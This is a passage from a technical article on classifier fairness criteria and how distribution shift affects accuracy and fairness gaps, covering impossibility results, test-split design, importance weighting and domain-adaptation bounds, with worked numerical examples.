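# Fairness and accuracy of classifiers under distribution shift

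## The basic terms of classification, fairness and distribution shift

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into classes. It might sort e-mails into spam or genuine mail, loan applicants into likely or unlikely to repay, or scans into diseased or healthy. In machine learning, a computer program derives the rule from past examples whose correct class is already recorded. Developers usually hold back some of those examples to test how often the finished rule classifies them correctly. Banks, hospitals and courts then apply the rule to new people, often in other places and in later years, who may differ from the people in the records. This difference is called distribution shift. It can make a classifier less accurate. It can also change how its errors are divided between groups, such as men and women or old and young people, so that a classifier that looked fair in its test treats these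 groups unequally in use.

This subject combines research on fairness with research on dataset shift. Researchers on educational testing proposed several statistical criteria of fairness in the 1960s and 1970s, and computer scientists rediscovered and extended them in the 2010s. Researchers on dataset shift have categorized the ways one population can differ from another.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

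A binary classifier assigns each case to one of two classes, positive or negative. A positive case has the property in question, whether that property is desirable (the applicant will repay) or undesirable (the patient has the disease). Let X be the features, the recorded facts about a person that the classifier uses; Y the true label, 1 if positive and 0 if negative; and A the group to which the person belongs. Most classifiers compute a score S from the features, often an estimate of the probability that Y = 1, and compare it with a threshold t. The prediction Ŷ is 1 if S exceeds t and 0 otherwise. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms and more missed cases.

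A confusion table counts the four possible results. The one below describes an invented clinic that screens 1,000 older and 1,000 younger patients for a disease.

| | Older, marked positive | Older, marked negative | Younger, marked positive | Younger, marked negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the disease | 320 true positives (TP) | 80 false negatives (FN) | 160 TP | 40 FN |
| Does not have it | 60 false positives (FP) | 540 true negatives (TN) | 80 FP | 720 TN |

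The usual measures are all ratios of these counts.

| Measure | Formula | Older | Younger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence, or base rate (p) | (TP + FN) / all | 40% | 20% |
| True positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 10% | 10% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | 84% | 67% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all | 86% | 88% |

TPR is the fraction of people with the disease whom the classifier marks positive, and FPR is the fraction of people without the disease whom it marks positive. PPV is the fraction of people marked positive who have the disease. Accuracy equals p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − FPR), where p is the prevalence, so it can differ between groups even when TPR and FPR are the same, as they are for the younger and older patients. Accuracy is higher for the younger patients because a larger share of them is healthy,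 and the classifier is right more often about healthy people than about sick people. For a disease that affects one person in a hundred, a classifier that never marks anybody positive is 99% accurate but detects no cases.

All of these except prevalence change with the threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) does not, because the curve plots TPR against FPR across all thresholds. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 when every positive scores higher than every negative.

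### What it can mean to treat groups alike

Leaving group membership out of the features does little to make a classifier fair, because other features often reveal it. Most researchers therefore judge fairness by the classifier's results, and require some statistical quantity to be equal in every group. The fairness gap is the difference between groups in that quantity.

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires the rate of positive predictions, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a), to be the same for every group a. The rationale is that each group has an equal claim to whatever a positive prediction brings. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers this appropriate for hiring or admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions, but hard to justify for predicting crime. In the invented clinic, the rates are 38% and 24%. Few people would want to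 close this gap of 14 percentage points, since twice as many of the older patients are ill.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections to demographic parity, drawing on earlier work by Dwork and others. First, a lender can satisfy it by choosing carefully among applicants from one group and carelessly among those from another, as long as it accepts the same percentage of each. Second, it rules out even a classifier that makes no mistakes when prevalence differs between the groups.

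Hardt and colleagues instead propose equalized odds, which requires that P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) be the same in every group for both y = 1 and y = 0, so that groups have equal TPR and equal FPR. The prediction may then be correlated with group membership only through the true label. A perfect classifier always meets this requirement. One that works well only for the majority does not, which gives its owner a reason to collect better data on the other groups. Equal opportunity is a weaker criterion that requires only equal TPR. Hardt and colleagues intend it for cases in which the positive label is the desirable one. In lending, for example, it requires that the same share of the people who would repay a loan get one in each group. Where a positive prediction leads to a penalty, false positives cause the harm, and equal TPR does not protect against them.

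Predictive parity requires the PPV, P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a), to be the same for every a, so that a positive result is equally likely to be correct whichever group the person belongs to. The clinic satisfies equalized odds exactly, but its PPV is about 17 percentage points higher for older patients than for younger ones, so a doctor there has reason to take an older patient's positive result more seriously.

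Calibration within groups requires that, among people in group a with score s, a fraction s be positive: P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s. Chouldechova's slightly looser version requires only that the fraction be the same in each group. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) defend the condition in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They argue that if a score of 0.7 corresponds to different risks in two groups, a judge or doctor who knows this has an incentive to treat people with that score differently according to group.

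Applying a threshold to a calibrated score can produce predictions that violate predictive parity. Suppose the score is calibrated in both groups and everyone above the threshold scores either 0.6 or 0.9. If four fifths of one group's positive predictions have a score of 0.9, its PPV is 84%; if four fifths of the other group's have a score of 0.6, its PPV is 66%.

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) sets out individual fairness, under which two people who are similar for the task at hand should receive similar predictions. This definition compares people instead of groups, and it requires an agreed measure of similarity.

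### Why the criteria conflict

It would be convenient to demand all of these at once. When prevalence differs between groups, arithmetic forbids it. Take a group with prevalence p. True positives make up a share p × TPR of the group, and false positives a share (1 − p) × FPR. The ratio of false to true positives is also, by the definition of PPV, (1 − PPV) / PPV. Setting the two expressions for this ratio equal and solving for FPR gives the equation on which Chouldechova builds:

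FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different p, the first factor differs while the other two agree, so FPR must differ unless the classifier raises no false alarms or finds no true positives. If the clinic required a PPV and TPR of 80% for everybody, its FPR would have to be about 13% among older patients and 5% among younger ones. A healthy older person would then be more than twice as likely as a healthy younger one to get a false alarm.

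The equation explains a dispute over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica objected that its false positive rate was higher for black than for white defendants. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that it satisfied predictive parity. Both findings can be true, because when recorded reoffending rates differ between groups, a score with predictive parity must have unequal error rates of some kind.

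One might hope to escape by reporting scores and leaving out the threshold. Kleinberg and colleagues close that route. They ask for calibration within groups together with two balance conditions, which carry the idea of equalized odds over to scores: truly positive people should have the same average score in both groups, and so should truly negative people. Call these averages y and x. Calibration makes the scores in a group add up to the number of positives in it, and so the average score in the group equals its prevalence:

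(1 − p)x + py = p

There is one such equation for each group, and x and y must satisfy both. If the prevalences are equal, the two equations are the same and have many solutions. If they differ, the only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which means that every negative person scores 0 and every positive person scores 1. No score therefore meets all three conditions unless prediction is perfect or the prevalences are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a score can nearly meet the conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the prevalences are nearly equal. The result holds however the scores arise, including when people assign them.

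Demographic parity can also conflict with equal TPR and FPR. In a group with prevalence p, the rate of positive predictions is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If two groups have the same TPR and FPR but different prevalence, their rates of positive predictions differ unless TPR equals FPR, in which case the classifier is no better than chance.

A classifier can satisfy any one of the criteria alone. Hardt and colleagues show how to reach equalized odds from an existing score by setting a separate threshold for each group, with some randomization where necessary. Which criterion to give up is a moral and legal question that the theorems don't resolve.

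### Source, target and the kinds of shift

Every measure so far is a probability defined over a particular population. If the clinic's classifier is used in a town where the disease is rarer, its PPV may change even though the rule and threshold stay the same. A claim that a classifier is fair or accurate is therefore imprecise unless it specifies the population.

The source distribution is the population and process that the training data come from, and the target distribution is the population and process that the classifier is used on. Each is a joint distribution of features, group and label, P(X, A, Y). In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) recommend the single term "dataset shift" for any difference between the joint distributions in training and in use. "Distribution shift" means the same. Two common causes are a skewed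 training sample, as when a bank learns about repayment only from the applicants it accepted, and a change in conditions from one year to the next or from one place to another.

Theorems about shift need to know what stays fixed as well as what moves, and for that purpose four kinds matter most.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How common each combination of features is | The chance of each label, given the features | A bank opens a branch in a university town. More applicants are young, but those with the same age, income and debts repay as often as before. |
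| Prevalence shift within groups | The share of positives in a group, perhaps by a different amount in each | What positives look like in each group, and what negatives look like | Influenza spreads faster among schoolchildren than among pensioners, with the usual symptoms in both. |
| Demographic shift | The sizes of the groups | Everything within each group | A clinic's opening hours change and more pensioners come, no sicker and no healthier than the pensioners it saw before. |
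| Concept shift | The relation between features and label | In the strict definition, how common each combination of features is | A school raises its pass mark, and pupils with the same record of homework now fail more often. |

Covariate shift changes P(X) and preserves P(Y | X). Prevalence shift within groups changes P(Y | A) and preserves P(X | Y, A). Demographic shift changes P(A) and preserves P(X, Y | A), an assumption that *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* (2023) states. Concept shift changes P(Y | X).

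Prevalence shift, in the second row, usually changes P(Y | X) as well. A child's fever is more likely to mean influenza in January than in July. This differs from concept shift because influenza still produces the same symptoms. Moreno-Torres and colleagues apply the idea of covariate shift to problems in which the features cause the label, and prevalence shift to those in which the label causes the features, as a disease causes its symptoms.

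Prevalence shift within groups is also more fine-grained than the older label shift, which uses one prevalence for the whole population and assumes that P(X | Y) stays fixed. In *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, Asiaee and Aryan (2026) allow each group's prevalence to change separately and prove that some fairness criteria, including equalized odds, still hold after the shift.

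Definitions vary between papers, especially for "covariate shift" and "label shift", so they need checking in each one. *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts*, a survey by Shao and colleagues (2024), uses "covariate shift" for any change in the distribution of the features and "label shift" for any change in the distribution of the labels, even if other distributions also change. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) use "covariate shift" even for a change of camera that makes the same skin condition look different, and "label shift" for a new way of assigning diagnoses. They add the word "exclusive" when they mean that nothing else changes. Another survey, *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022), requires P(X | Y, A) to stay fixed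 under label shift, which makes its definition close to the second row of the table. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found a definition of covariate shift under which P(Y | X) changes, whereas the common definition keeps it fixed.

The narrow definitions can also overlap, as *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out. If the features fully determine the label, P(Y | X) is always 0 or 1. A change in prevalence then makes some features more common but leaves P(Y | X) the same, so it is both a prevalence shift and a covariate shift.

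In practice, several kinds of shift can also occur together. Schrouff and colleagues call this a compound shift and give the example of a new imaging device, which produces different images and may reach different patients, a different share of whom are sick.

### Random and structured splits

Developers seldom have labelled data from the target when they build a classifier, so they divide a single data set into a training part and a test part. How they divide it determines whether the test part contains any shift. A random split assigns each example at random, so both parts represent the source distribution and differ only by chance. A structured split holds out whole units, such as all records after a certain year, all patients of one hospital, every recording of a given person, or an entire region. The test part then comes from units absent from the training part, and it may differ from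 the training part in any of the ways above.

One data set can supply both the source and the target distribution. Schrouff and colleagues used records from the intensive care units of a Boston hospital to predict from a patient's first 24 hours whether the stay would exceed three days. They took the general medical, surgical and trauma units as the source and held out all patients in the two cardiac units as the target. They trained on 80% of the patients in the general units, used 10% to tune the model and kept the last 10% to test it on the source distribution.

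## What a random split estimates, and what theory says it leaves out

A random split estimates one quantity, the classifier's accuracy on the source distribution, and probability theory shows how far off the estimate is likely to be. Suppose a developer sets aside m independent examples from the source and finishes the classifier without using them. Each test example then works like the toss of a biased coin that comes up "correct" with a probability equal to the true source accuracy. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the share of correct answers in the test misses the true accuracy by ε or more:

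P(|test accuracy − source accuracy| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2mε²)

Any two of the sample size, the margin and the confidence level determine the third, as *Testing for Overfitting* (2023) points out. If the developer accepts a probability δ of being wrong, the margin is

ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2m)

For 2,000 test examples and δ = 5%, the margin is about 3 percentage points, so a test score of 95% gives a range of 92% to 98% for the source accuracy. Narrowing the margin to 1 point takes about 18,400 examples, because it shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. The formula does not depend on the number of features, the kind or size of classifier, or the shape of the source distribution. It is also cautious, since the usual normal approximation gives a margin of about 1 point for the same 2,000 examples when accuracy is near 95%.

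The inequality also applies to TPR, FPR and PPV, but m then counts only the examples in the rate's denominator. If 200 of the 2,000 test examples come from a minority group and a fifth of those are positive, the group's TPR is estimated from 40 examples and has a margin of 21 points. A test set large enough to estimate overall accuracy precisely can therefore still give a very imprecise estimate of a fairness gap.

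Using the test score to predict accuracy in deployment requires three assumptions, each of which can fail while the others hold: the test set did not influence any choices in building the classifier, the examples are independent, and the target distribution is the same as the source distribution.

### When the test set guides choices

Hoeffding's inequality requires a classifier that does not depend on the test sample. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) shows why the inequality is useless for training data. A classifier that memorizes its training examples scores 100% on them whatever its true accuracy, so the score no longer behaves like a run of independent coin tosses. The same problem gradually develops with a test set when developers try many versions of a classifier on it and keep the best.

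The damage depends on how they arrive at the versions. If they fix all k versions before looking at any score, they can allow each one a failure probability of δ/k. The margin then grows slowly, from 3 points for one version to 4.6 for a hundred. If each new version depends on earlier scores, the error can grow much faster, in proportion to √(k/m) instead of √(log k/m). The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) demonstrates this with a procedure that generates k random labeling rules, discards those that score below 50% on the test set, and lets the rest vote. With 1,000 rules and 2,000 test examples, the vote would be right on roughly 65% of the test set but only half of new cases.

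Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, warn that using a test set repeatedly can easily lead to overfitting it, and offer a method for reusing one safely. The textbook describes another option for public competitions, in which organizers announce a new score only when it beats the previous best by a set margin, so that competitors learn little from each attempt.

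Reusing a test set seems to do less harm in practice than the worst case allows. Researchers have built new test sets for two heavily used image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by following the original procedures. Classifiers that did better on the old test images generally did better on the new ones too, even though later classifiers had more opportunity to adapt to the old images. One likely reason is that developers mostly try variations on a few designs. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that such classifiers agree with one another much more than their accuracies would imply, so a thousand attempts amount to far fewer distinct ones. However, all the classifiers lost accuracy on the new images, which suggests that even carefully imitating the original procedures produces a slightly different distribution.

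### When examples are not independent

Many data sets contain several records of the same person or place. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give the example of 600 short stretches of brain recording from only 30 people. For a claim about new people, the sample size is 30. Hoeffding's margin is about 6 points for 600 independent examples but about 25 points for 30.

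A random split of such records causes a worse problem than too narrow a margin. It puts recordings of the same person in both the training and test data, so a classifier can score well by matching a test recording to that person's training recordings, which are labeled with the diagnosis. It can't do this for new patients. Repeating the split many times and averaging the scores doesn't help. Baygin and colleagues explain that the scores may agree closely because every repetition has the same flaw.

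The remedy is old. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* says Woody Bledsoe may have been the first to use separate training and test data. He trained a character recognizer on the handwriting of 40 people and tested it on the handwriting of 10 others.

When records follow the same places through time, a random split can cause two forms of leakage, meaning that training uses information that would not be available in use. Cerqua, Letta and Pinto (2024), in *On the (Mis)Use of Machine Learning with Panel Data*, describe a table with one row per county and year. A random split by row might put a county's fifth year in the test set and its other six years in the training set. The classifier is then trained on data from the same county, and from years later than the one it has to predict.

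Whether a leak matters depends on the purpose. An economist who wants to estimate figures for counties that never reported any should hold out whole counties, but can let the same years appear in both the training and test sets. To forecast next year's figures, the economist should hold out the latest years, but can let the same counties appear in both sets, because the model will be used on counties it was trained on. A random split by row suits neither purpose, because it lets the same counties and the same years appear in both sets.

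### When the target differs from the source

Suppose now that the examples are independent and nobody has looked at the test set. A classifier is 97% accurate on a group that makes up 90% of the source and 77% accurate on the remaining 10%. A random split reports, apart from sampling error,

0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 77% = 95%

The product then becomes popular with the smaller group, which grows to half of all users. Nothing changes within either group, so this is a pure demographic shift. The accuracy in use is

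0.5 × 97% + 0.5 × 77% = 87%

This is 8 points below the test score, far outside the margin of 3. A larger test set would only make the score look more certain, since with 200,000 examples the margin falls to 0.3 points around the same 95%. Hoeffding's inequality still holds, but it bounds accuracy on the source.

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) describe source and target this way in *WILDS*, a collection of ten data sets with shifts from real applications. Both are mixtures of domains, such as hospitals or regions, in different proportions. When every target domain also occurs in the source, a developer who records accuracy for each domain can recompute the average for any new mixture. The precision of that average then depends on the rarest domain. In the example, the 77% would be based on about 200 of the 2,000 test examples, with a margin of nearly 10 points. When the target contains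 a hospital that is absent from the source, the developer has no accuracy figure for that hospital to include in the average.

Random splitting can also remove a shift present in the original data. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* describes this happening with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The US standards institute had taken its training digits from Census Bureau employees and its test digits from high school students. The creators of MNIST mixed the two sources before dividing them again, so the standard MNIST test does not measure how well a classifier trained on the employees' digits classifies the students' digits.

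### Importance weighting

Recomputing an average for a new mixture of groups is a simple case of importance weighting, a correction for covariate shift that goes back to a paper by Shimodaira in 2000. Instead of a few groups it considers every combination of features x, and gives each source example the weight

w(x) = P_target(x) / P_source(x)

An example counts double if its kind is twice as common in the target as in the source. Under covariate shift, the classifier's chance of being right on a case with features x is the same in both distributions, so the expected value of the weighted accuracy on source data is the target accuracy. In the example with two groups, the weights are 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 and 0.5/0.1 = 5, and the weighted accuracy is again 87%. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, applied this weighting to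 cross-validation, in which each part of the data serves in turn as the test set. Ordinary cross-validation gives a biased estimate under covariate shift, and the weighted version overcomes this, according to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024).

Computing the weights requires features from the target but no labels. It also requires overlap, which means that every kind of case that occurs in the target must also occur in the source. Otherwise the denominator is zero. A bank that has never lent to anyone under 25 has no young borrowers to weight more heavily. If people under 25 make up 30% of its new applicants, its classifier's accuracy on them could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the overall accuracy could lie anywhere in a range 30 points wide.

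Thin overlap causes problems well before the denominator reaches zero, because a few rare examples receive very large weights and the estimate then depends on whether the classifier gets those few right. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², measures the resulting loss of precision. For the two groups it is 720, so 2,000 weighted examples give about the same precision as 720 unweighted ones, and the margin of error widens from 3 to 5 points. If the second group had made up only 1% of the source, the effective sample size would be 79.

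*Transporting Randomized Trial Effects to Real-World Populations via Riesz-Calibrated Optimal Transport* (2026) reports a similar decline in simulations of a related problem, applying the results of a medical trial to a wider population. With 2,000 people, the effective sample size of one set of weights fell from 828 to 134 as overlap weakened. For another set it fell only from 899 to 644, but according to the paper, such a figure should not be taken as reassurance, because weights can look stable when they correct too little.

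*Outcome Assumptions and Duality Theory for Balancing Weights* (2022) stresses that overlap is a demanding condition when there are many features, since almost every person has some unusual combination of them. *ODD* (2025), which proposes a way to estimate accuracy after a shift, notes that overlap is also hard to measure properly, because doing so requires accurate estimates of both distributions, which are difficult to obtain in high dimensions. According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), much of the theory avoids the difficulty by assuming that the weights have an upper limit or that the analyst knows them exactly.

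A common compromise is to raise each weight to a power between 0 and 1. This pulls extreme weights toward 1 and makes the estimate less variable, but leaves some of the shift uncorrected. As *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) explains, the best power depends on things the analyst usually doesn't know, such as how severe the shift is and how accurate the estimated weights are.

### A bound on the target error

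Importance weighting assumes that the relation between features and label stays fixed. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, drop that assumption and ask how bad the target error can be. One of their examples is a spam filter trained on many people's e-mail and then used by someone new. Let H be the set of rules from which the training procedure chooses, such as all linear rules, and let h be the chosen one. Its error rates on source and target, ε_S(h) and ε_T(h), satisfy

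ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

| Term | Meaning | Data needed to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| ε_S(h) | The classifier's error on the source | Labelled source examples |
| ½ d(S, T) | The largest difference between source and target in how often two rules from H disagree | Unlabelled examples from both |
| λ | The smallest sum of source error and target error that any single rule in H achieves | Labelled examples from both |

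To prove the bound, let h* be the rule that achieves λ. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate is at most ½ d(S, T) higher on the target than on the source. On the source, they disagree only where one of them is wrong, which happens at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*) of the time. Adding these terms gives the bound, since ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*) = λ.

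A random split measures only the source error in the formula. A developer can estimate the divergence d by training a second classifier to tell source examples from target examples. The better it does, the larger the divergence. Because d is measured only over disagreements between rules in H, it is smaller than a general distance between distributions and can be estimated from a finite sample.

λ is large when no rule in H works well on both distributions. If one user regards newsletters as spam and another wants to read them, a filter that sees only the text of a message must fail one of them. Good source accuracy is then no reason to expect good target accuracy, even if both users receive exactly the same messages. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) finds the same three ingredients throughout this family of bounds.

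*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) shows why the second and third terms matter. It proves that, without labelled target data, covariate shift does not guarantee successful learning, even if either the features are similar or one rule works on both distributions. It also constructs pairs of tasks that look identical in the available data, where training on weighted examples greatly improves the classifier in one task and ruins it in the other.

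The bound is usually too pessimistic, though, to be of much use as a forecast. In the example with two groups, the source error is 5% and the true target error is 13%. If H contains two rules that disagree on exactly the members of the second group, the divergence term is 40 points, because that group grows from 10% to 50%. The upper bound on target error is then at least 45%.

Estimating the divergence adds an allowance for sampling error. For linear rules on nine features, with 2,000 unlabelled examples from each distribution, that allowance alone exceeds 100 points, and bringing it below 5 takes about two million examples. Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024) object in *Beyond Discrepancy* that such bounds describe the worst case, whereas many classifiers work well on targets that look quite unlike their source. A large divergence is therefore weak evidence that a classifier will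 fail.

### Why source data cannot rule out concept shift

Suppose a school has a classifier that predicts which pupils will pass, and it plans to raise the pass mark next year. Its records of past pupils are the same whether or not it carries out the plan, so any test computed from them gives the same result either way, even though the classifier's accuracy next year may differ greatly. In the extreme case, where a change reverses every label, a classifier with 95% accuracy would fall to 5%. This limit applies to structured splits as well as random ones. Holding out last year's pupils can reveal a change that has already happened, but it cannot rule out a future one.

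Even with unlabelled data from the target, estimating a classifier's accuracy there requires an assumption about the shift. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that the source distribution and the target's features determine the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if the assumption also determines P(Y | X) in the target. The paper also shows that assuming covariate shift and assuming label shift can lead to different answers from the same data.

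Suppose the invented clinic's classifier uses a single symptom and marks everyone who has it as positive. Among the younger patients, 24% have the symptom, and 67% of those have the disease. At a new branch, 38% of patients have the symptom. If this is a covariate shift, the same share of patients with the symptom have the disease, so the PPV is still 67%. If it is a prevalence shift, the symptom still appears in 80% of sick people and 10% of healthy ones, so the prevalence at the branch must be 40% and the PPV is 84%. The clinic's records and the symptoms at the branch fit both explanations equally well.

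Estimates from unlabelled data can still be useful for some kinds of shift. Garg and colleagues set a confidence threshold so that the share of source examples above it equals the source accuracy. They then use the share of target examples above the same threshold as the estimate of target accuracy. Across a range of image and text data sets, this was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. They also prove that the method must fail for some shifts, and there is no way to tell from the unlabelled data whether a given shift is one of them.

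A few target labels are sometimes enough to identify which feature will work on the target. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe a problem in which one of two features is known to classify both source and target well, and the developer has to find out which. In one version, the other feature does badly even on the source, so the developer can rule it out using source data. In a second, both features do well on the source, but the developer can rule one out using unlabelled target data. In a third, the two features look symmetric without target labels, but a small number of labels is enough to choose between them.

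### Where random splits are the right test

A random split is still valid when the target distribution is the same as the source. If an archive has a million documents to sort, labels a random 5,000 of them and uses a classifier for the rest, Hoeffding's inequality applies in full. Holding out whole authors or decades would test the classifier on a harder problem than the archive has. Cerqua and colleagues likewise accept random splits for data that have no structure in time or between units, or that one can reasonably treat as independent draws from one distribution.

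Random splits also let researchers compare classifiers on equal terms. Two classifiers evaluated on the same test set are scored on the same hard cases, so much of the sampling error affects both equally. If exactly one of the two is correct on 4% of 2,000 test examples, the margin of error for the difference in their accuracies is about 0.9 points, compared with roughly 1.4 if each were evaluated on a separate test set.

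*The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, argues that such tests are scientifically useful mainly for ranking classifiers, because the ranking often carries over from one data set to another while accuracy figures do not. Its most striking example is ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images that researchers designed to resemble ImageNet only in size. When they trained the leading designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

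That finding concerns designs retrained on each new data set. The ranking can change when a finished classifier is moved to a new population. Suppose a competitor to the classifier with 97% and 77% accuracy reaches 94% on the large group and 90% on the small one. The competitor is less accurate on the random split (93.6% against 95%) but more accurate when the groups are equal in size (92% against 87%).

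## Theorems on which fairness criteria survive which shifts

Each fairness criterion depends on only some of the probabilities that describe a population, so after a shift a classifier can stop satisfying one criterion and still satisfy another. The theorems give what must stay fixed for a given fairness gap to stay the same. They apply to a classifier that is not retrained or adjusted after the shift.

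### Conditions under which a gap stays the same

*Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2019) gives the most general conditions, which Schrouff and colleagues restate. Let V be the classifier's inputs, which may include the group A. Let S now stand for the environment instead of the score, with S = 0 for the source and S = 1 for the target. The notation V ⊥ S | A means that V is independent of S given A, so within each group every combination of inputs is as common in the target as in the source.

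| Gap that stays the same | Sufficient condition |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | V ⊥ S given A |
| Equalized odds | V ⊥ S given Y and A |
| TPR alone (equal opportunity) | V ⊥ S given A, among people with Y = 1 |
| FPR alone | V ⊥ S given A, among people with Y = 0 |

The proof is short. The rate of positive predictions in group a is

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, S = s) = Σᵥ P(Ŷ = 1 | V = v) × P(V = v | A = a, S = s)

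The first factor depends only on the classifier, which does not change. If V ⊥ S | A, the second factor is also the same in both environments, so each group's rate of positive predictions and the gap between the groups stay the same. Repeating the argument among people with the same true label gives the results for TPR and FPR.

These conditions keep a gap the same size as in the source, where it may be large. Whether they hold depends on the classifier's inputs as well as on the shift. Singh and colleagues illustrate both points with a simulated flu classifier that can use a patient's age group, exposure to the virus and temperature. Some sites have clinicians take the temperature and others let patients report it, so a classifier that uses temperature fails the conditions. One that uses only age group and exposure satisfies them, and its accuracy stayed stable across the simulated sites.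 But it violated equalized odds badly until the researchers added a fairness constraint to its training.

Neither condition alone is enough for predictive parity, because PPV depends on both the inputs and the labels. Predictive parity holds after the shift if the joint distribution of inputs and labels stays the same within each group. The four kinds of shift then affect the gaps as follows.

| Kind of shift | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Predictive parity gap |
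|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic shift | Same | Same | Same |
| Prevalence shift within groups | Can change | Same | Can change |
| Covariate shift | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Concept shift, with each group's features unchanged | Same | Can change | Can change |

Concept shift does not affect demographic parity, because that criterion does not depend on the true labels. Suppose a school's classifier marks 60 of 100 boys and 60 of 100 girls as likely to pass. In each group, 50 of the marked pupils and 10 of the others pass, so the TPR is 83% for both. After the school changes its exam, 40 of the marked boys and none of the other boys pass, while 40 of the marked girls and 8 of the other girls pass. The TPR rises to 100% for boys and remains 83% for girls, but demographic parity still holds because the classifier marks the same pupils as before.

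### When only the sizes of the groups change

A pure demographic shift preserves every gap, since nothing changes within any group. Overall figures can still move, and how far they move depends on the gap. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, prove that a classifier satisfies demographic parity exactly when its overall rate of positive predictions is the same for every mix of groups. If group 1 makes up a share π of the population and the groups have rates r₀ and r₁, the overall rate is

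r₀ + π(r₁ − r₀)

The invented clinic's classifier marks 24% of younger and 38% of older patients positive. Its overall positive rate therefore ranges from 24% when all patients are younger to 38% when all are older, and this 14-point difference is the demographic parity gap. Taturyan and colleagues prove a similar result for equal opportunity: a classifier satisfies it exactly when its overall TPR does not depend on what share of the people with a positive label belongs to each group. The clinic's classifier has a TPR of 80% in both groups, so it finds 80% of the sick patients regardless of how many of them are younger or older.

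The guarantee covers only the groups in the analysis. A classifier can have equal TPRs for men and women but a lower TPR for elderly women. If the share of women who are elderly rises, the TPR for women falls. This is a demographic shift if the groups are defined by both age and sex, but if they are defined by sex alone, it is a change in the features of women.

### When prevalence changes within groups

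Asiaee and Aryan study prevalence shift within groups, which keeps P(X | Y, A) fixed, so the condition for equalized odds holds by assumption. Each group keeps its TPR and FPR at every threshold, and therefore its AUC, so a classifier that satisfied equalized odds in the source still does in the target. The rate of positive predictions, p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, can move because it depends on the prevalence p. So can the PPV:

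PPV = p × TPR / [p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR]

For example, a classifier might have a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20% in each of two groups of 1,000 people, both with a prevalence of 30%. The prevalence in one group then rises to 50%.

| | Prevalence 30% | Prevalence 50% |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 240 | 400 |
| False negatives | 60 | 100 |
| False positives | 140 | 100 |
| True negatives | 560 | 400 |
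| TPR | 80% | 80% |
| FPR | 20% | 20% |
| Rate of positive predictions | 38% | 50% |
| PPV | 63% | 80% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |

The other group keeps the values in the left-hand column. The demographic parity gap has grown from 0 to 12 points and the predictive parity gap from 0 to 17, while equalized odds still holds. Monitoring only accuracy would miss these changes, because the classifier correctly classifies 80% of positives and 80% of negatives, so its accuracy is the same whatever their proportions. With an FPR of 10%, accuracy would have fallen from 87% to 85%.

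The new gap in positive predictions is a problem for some uses but not others. A doctor would want a disease-screening classifier to flag more people in the group where more are now ill. But an employer required to accept the same share of each group would violate that requirement by following the classifier's predictions.

Asiaee and Aryan also prove that a useful classifier can rarely satisfy demographic parity both before and after such a shift. Write D for TPR − FPR, which is zero when the classifier does no better than chance. The rate of positive predictions is then FPR + pD. Let p₀ and p₁ be the prevalences of the two groups before the shift, and p₀′ and p₁′ those after it. Demographic parity at both times requires

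FPR₀ + p₀D₀ = FPR₁ + p₁D₁

FPR₀ + p₀′D₀ = FPR₁ + p₁′D₁

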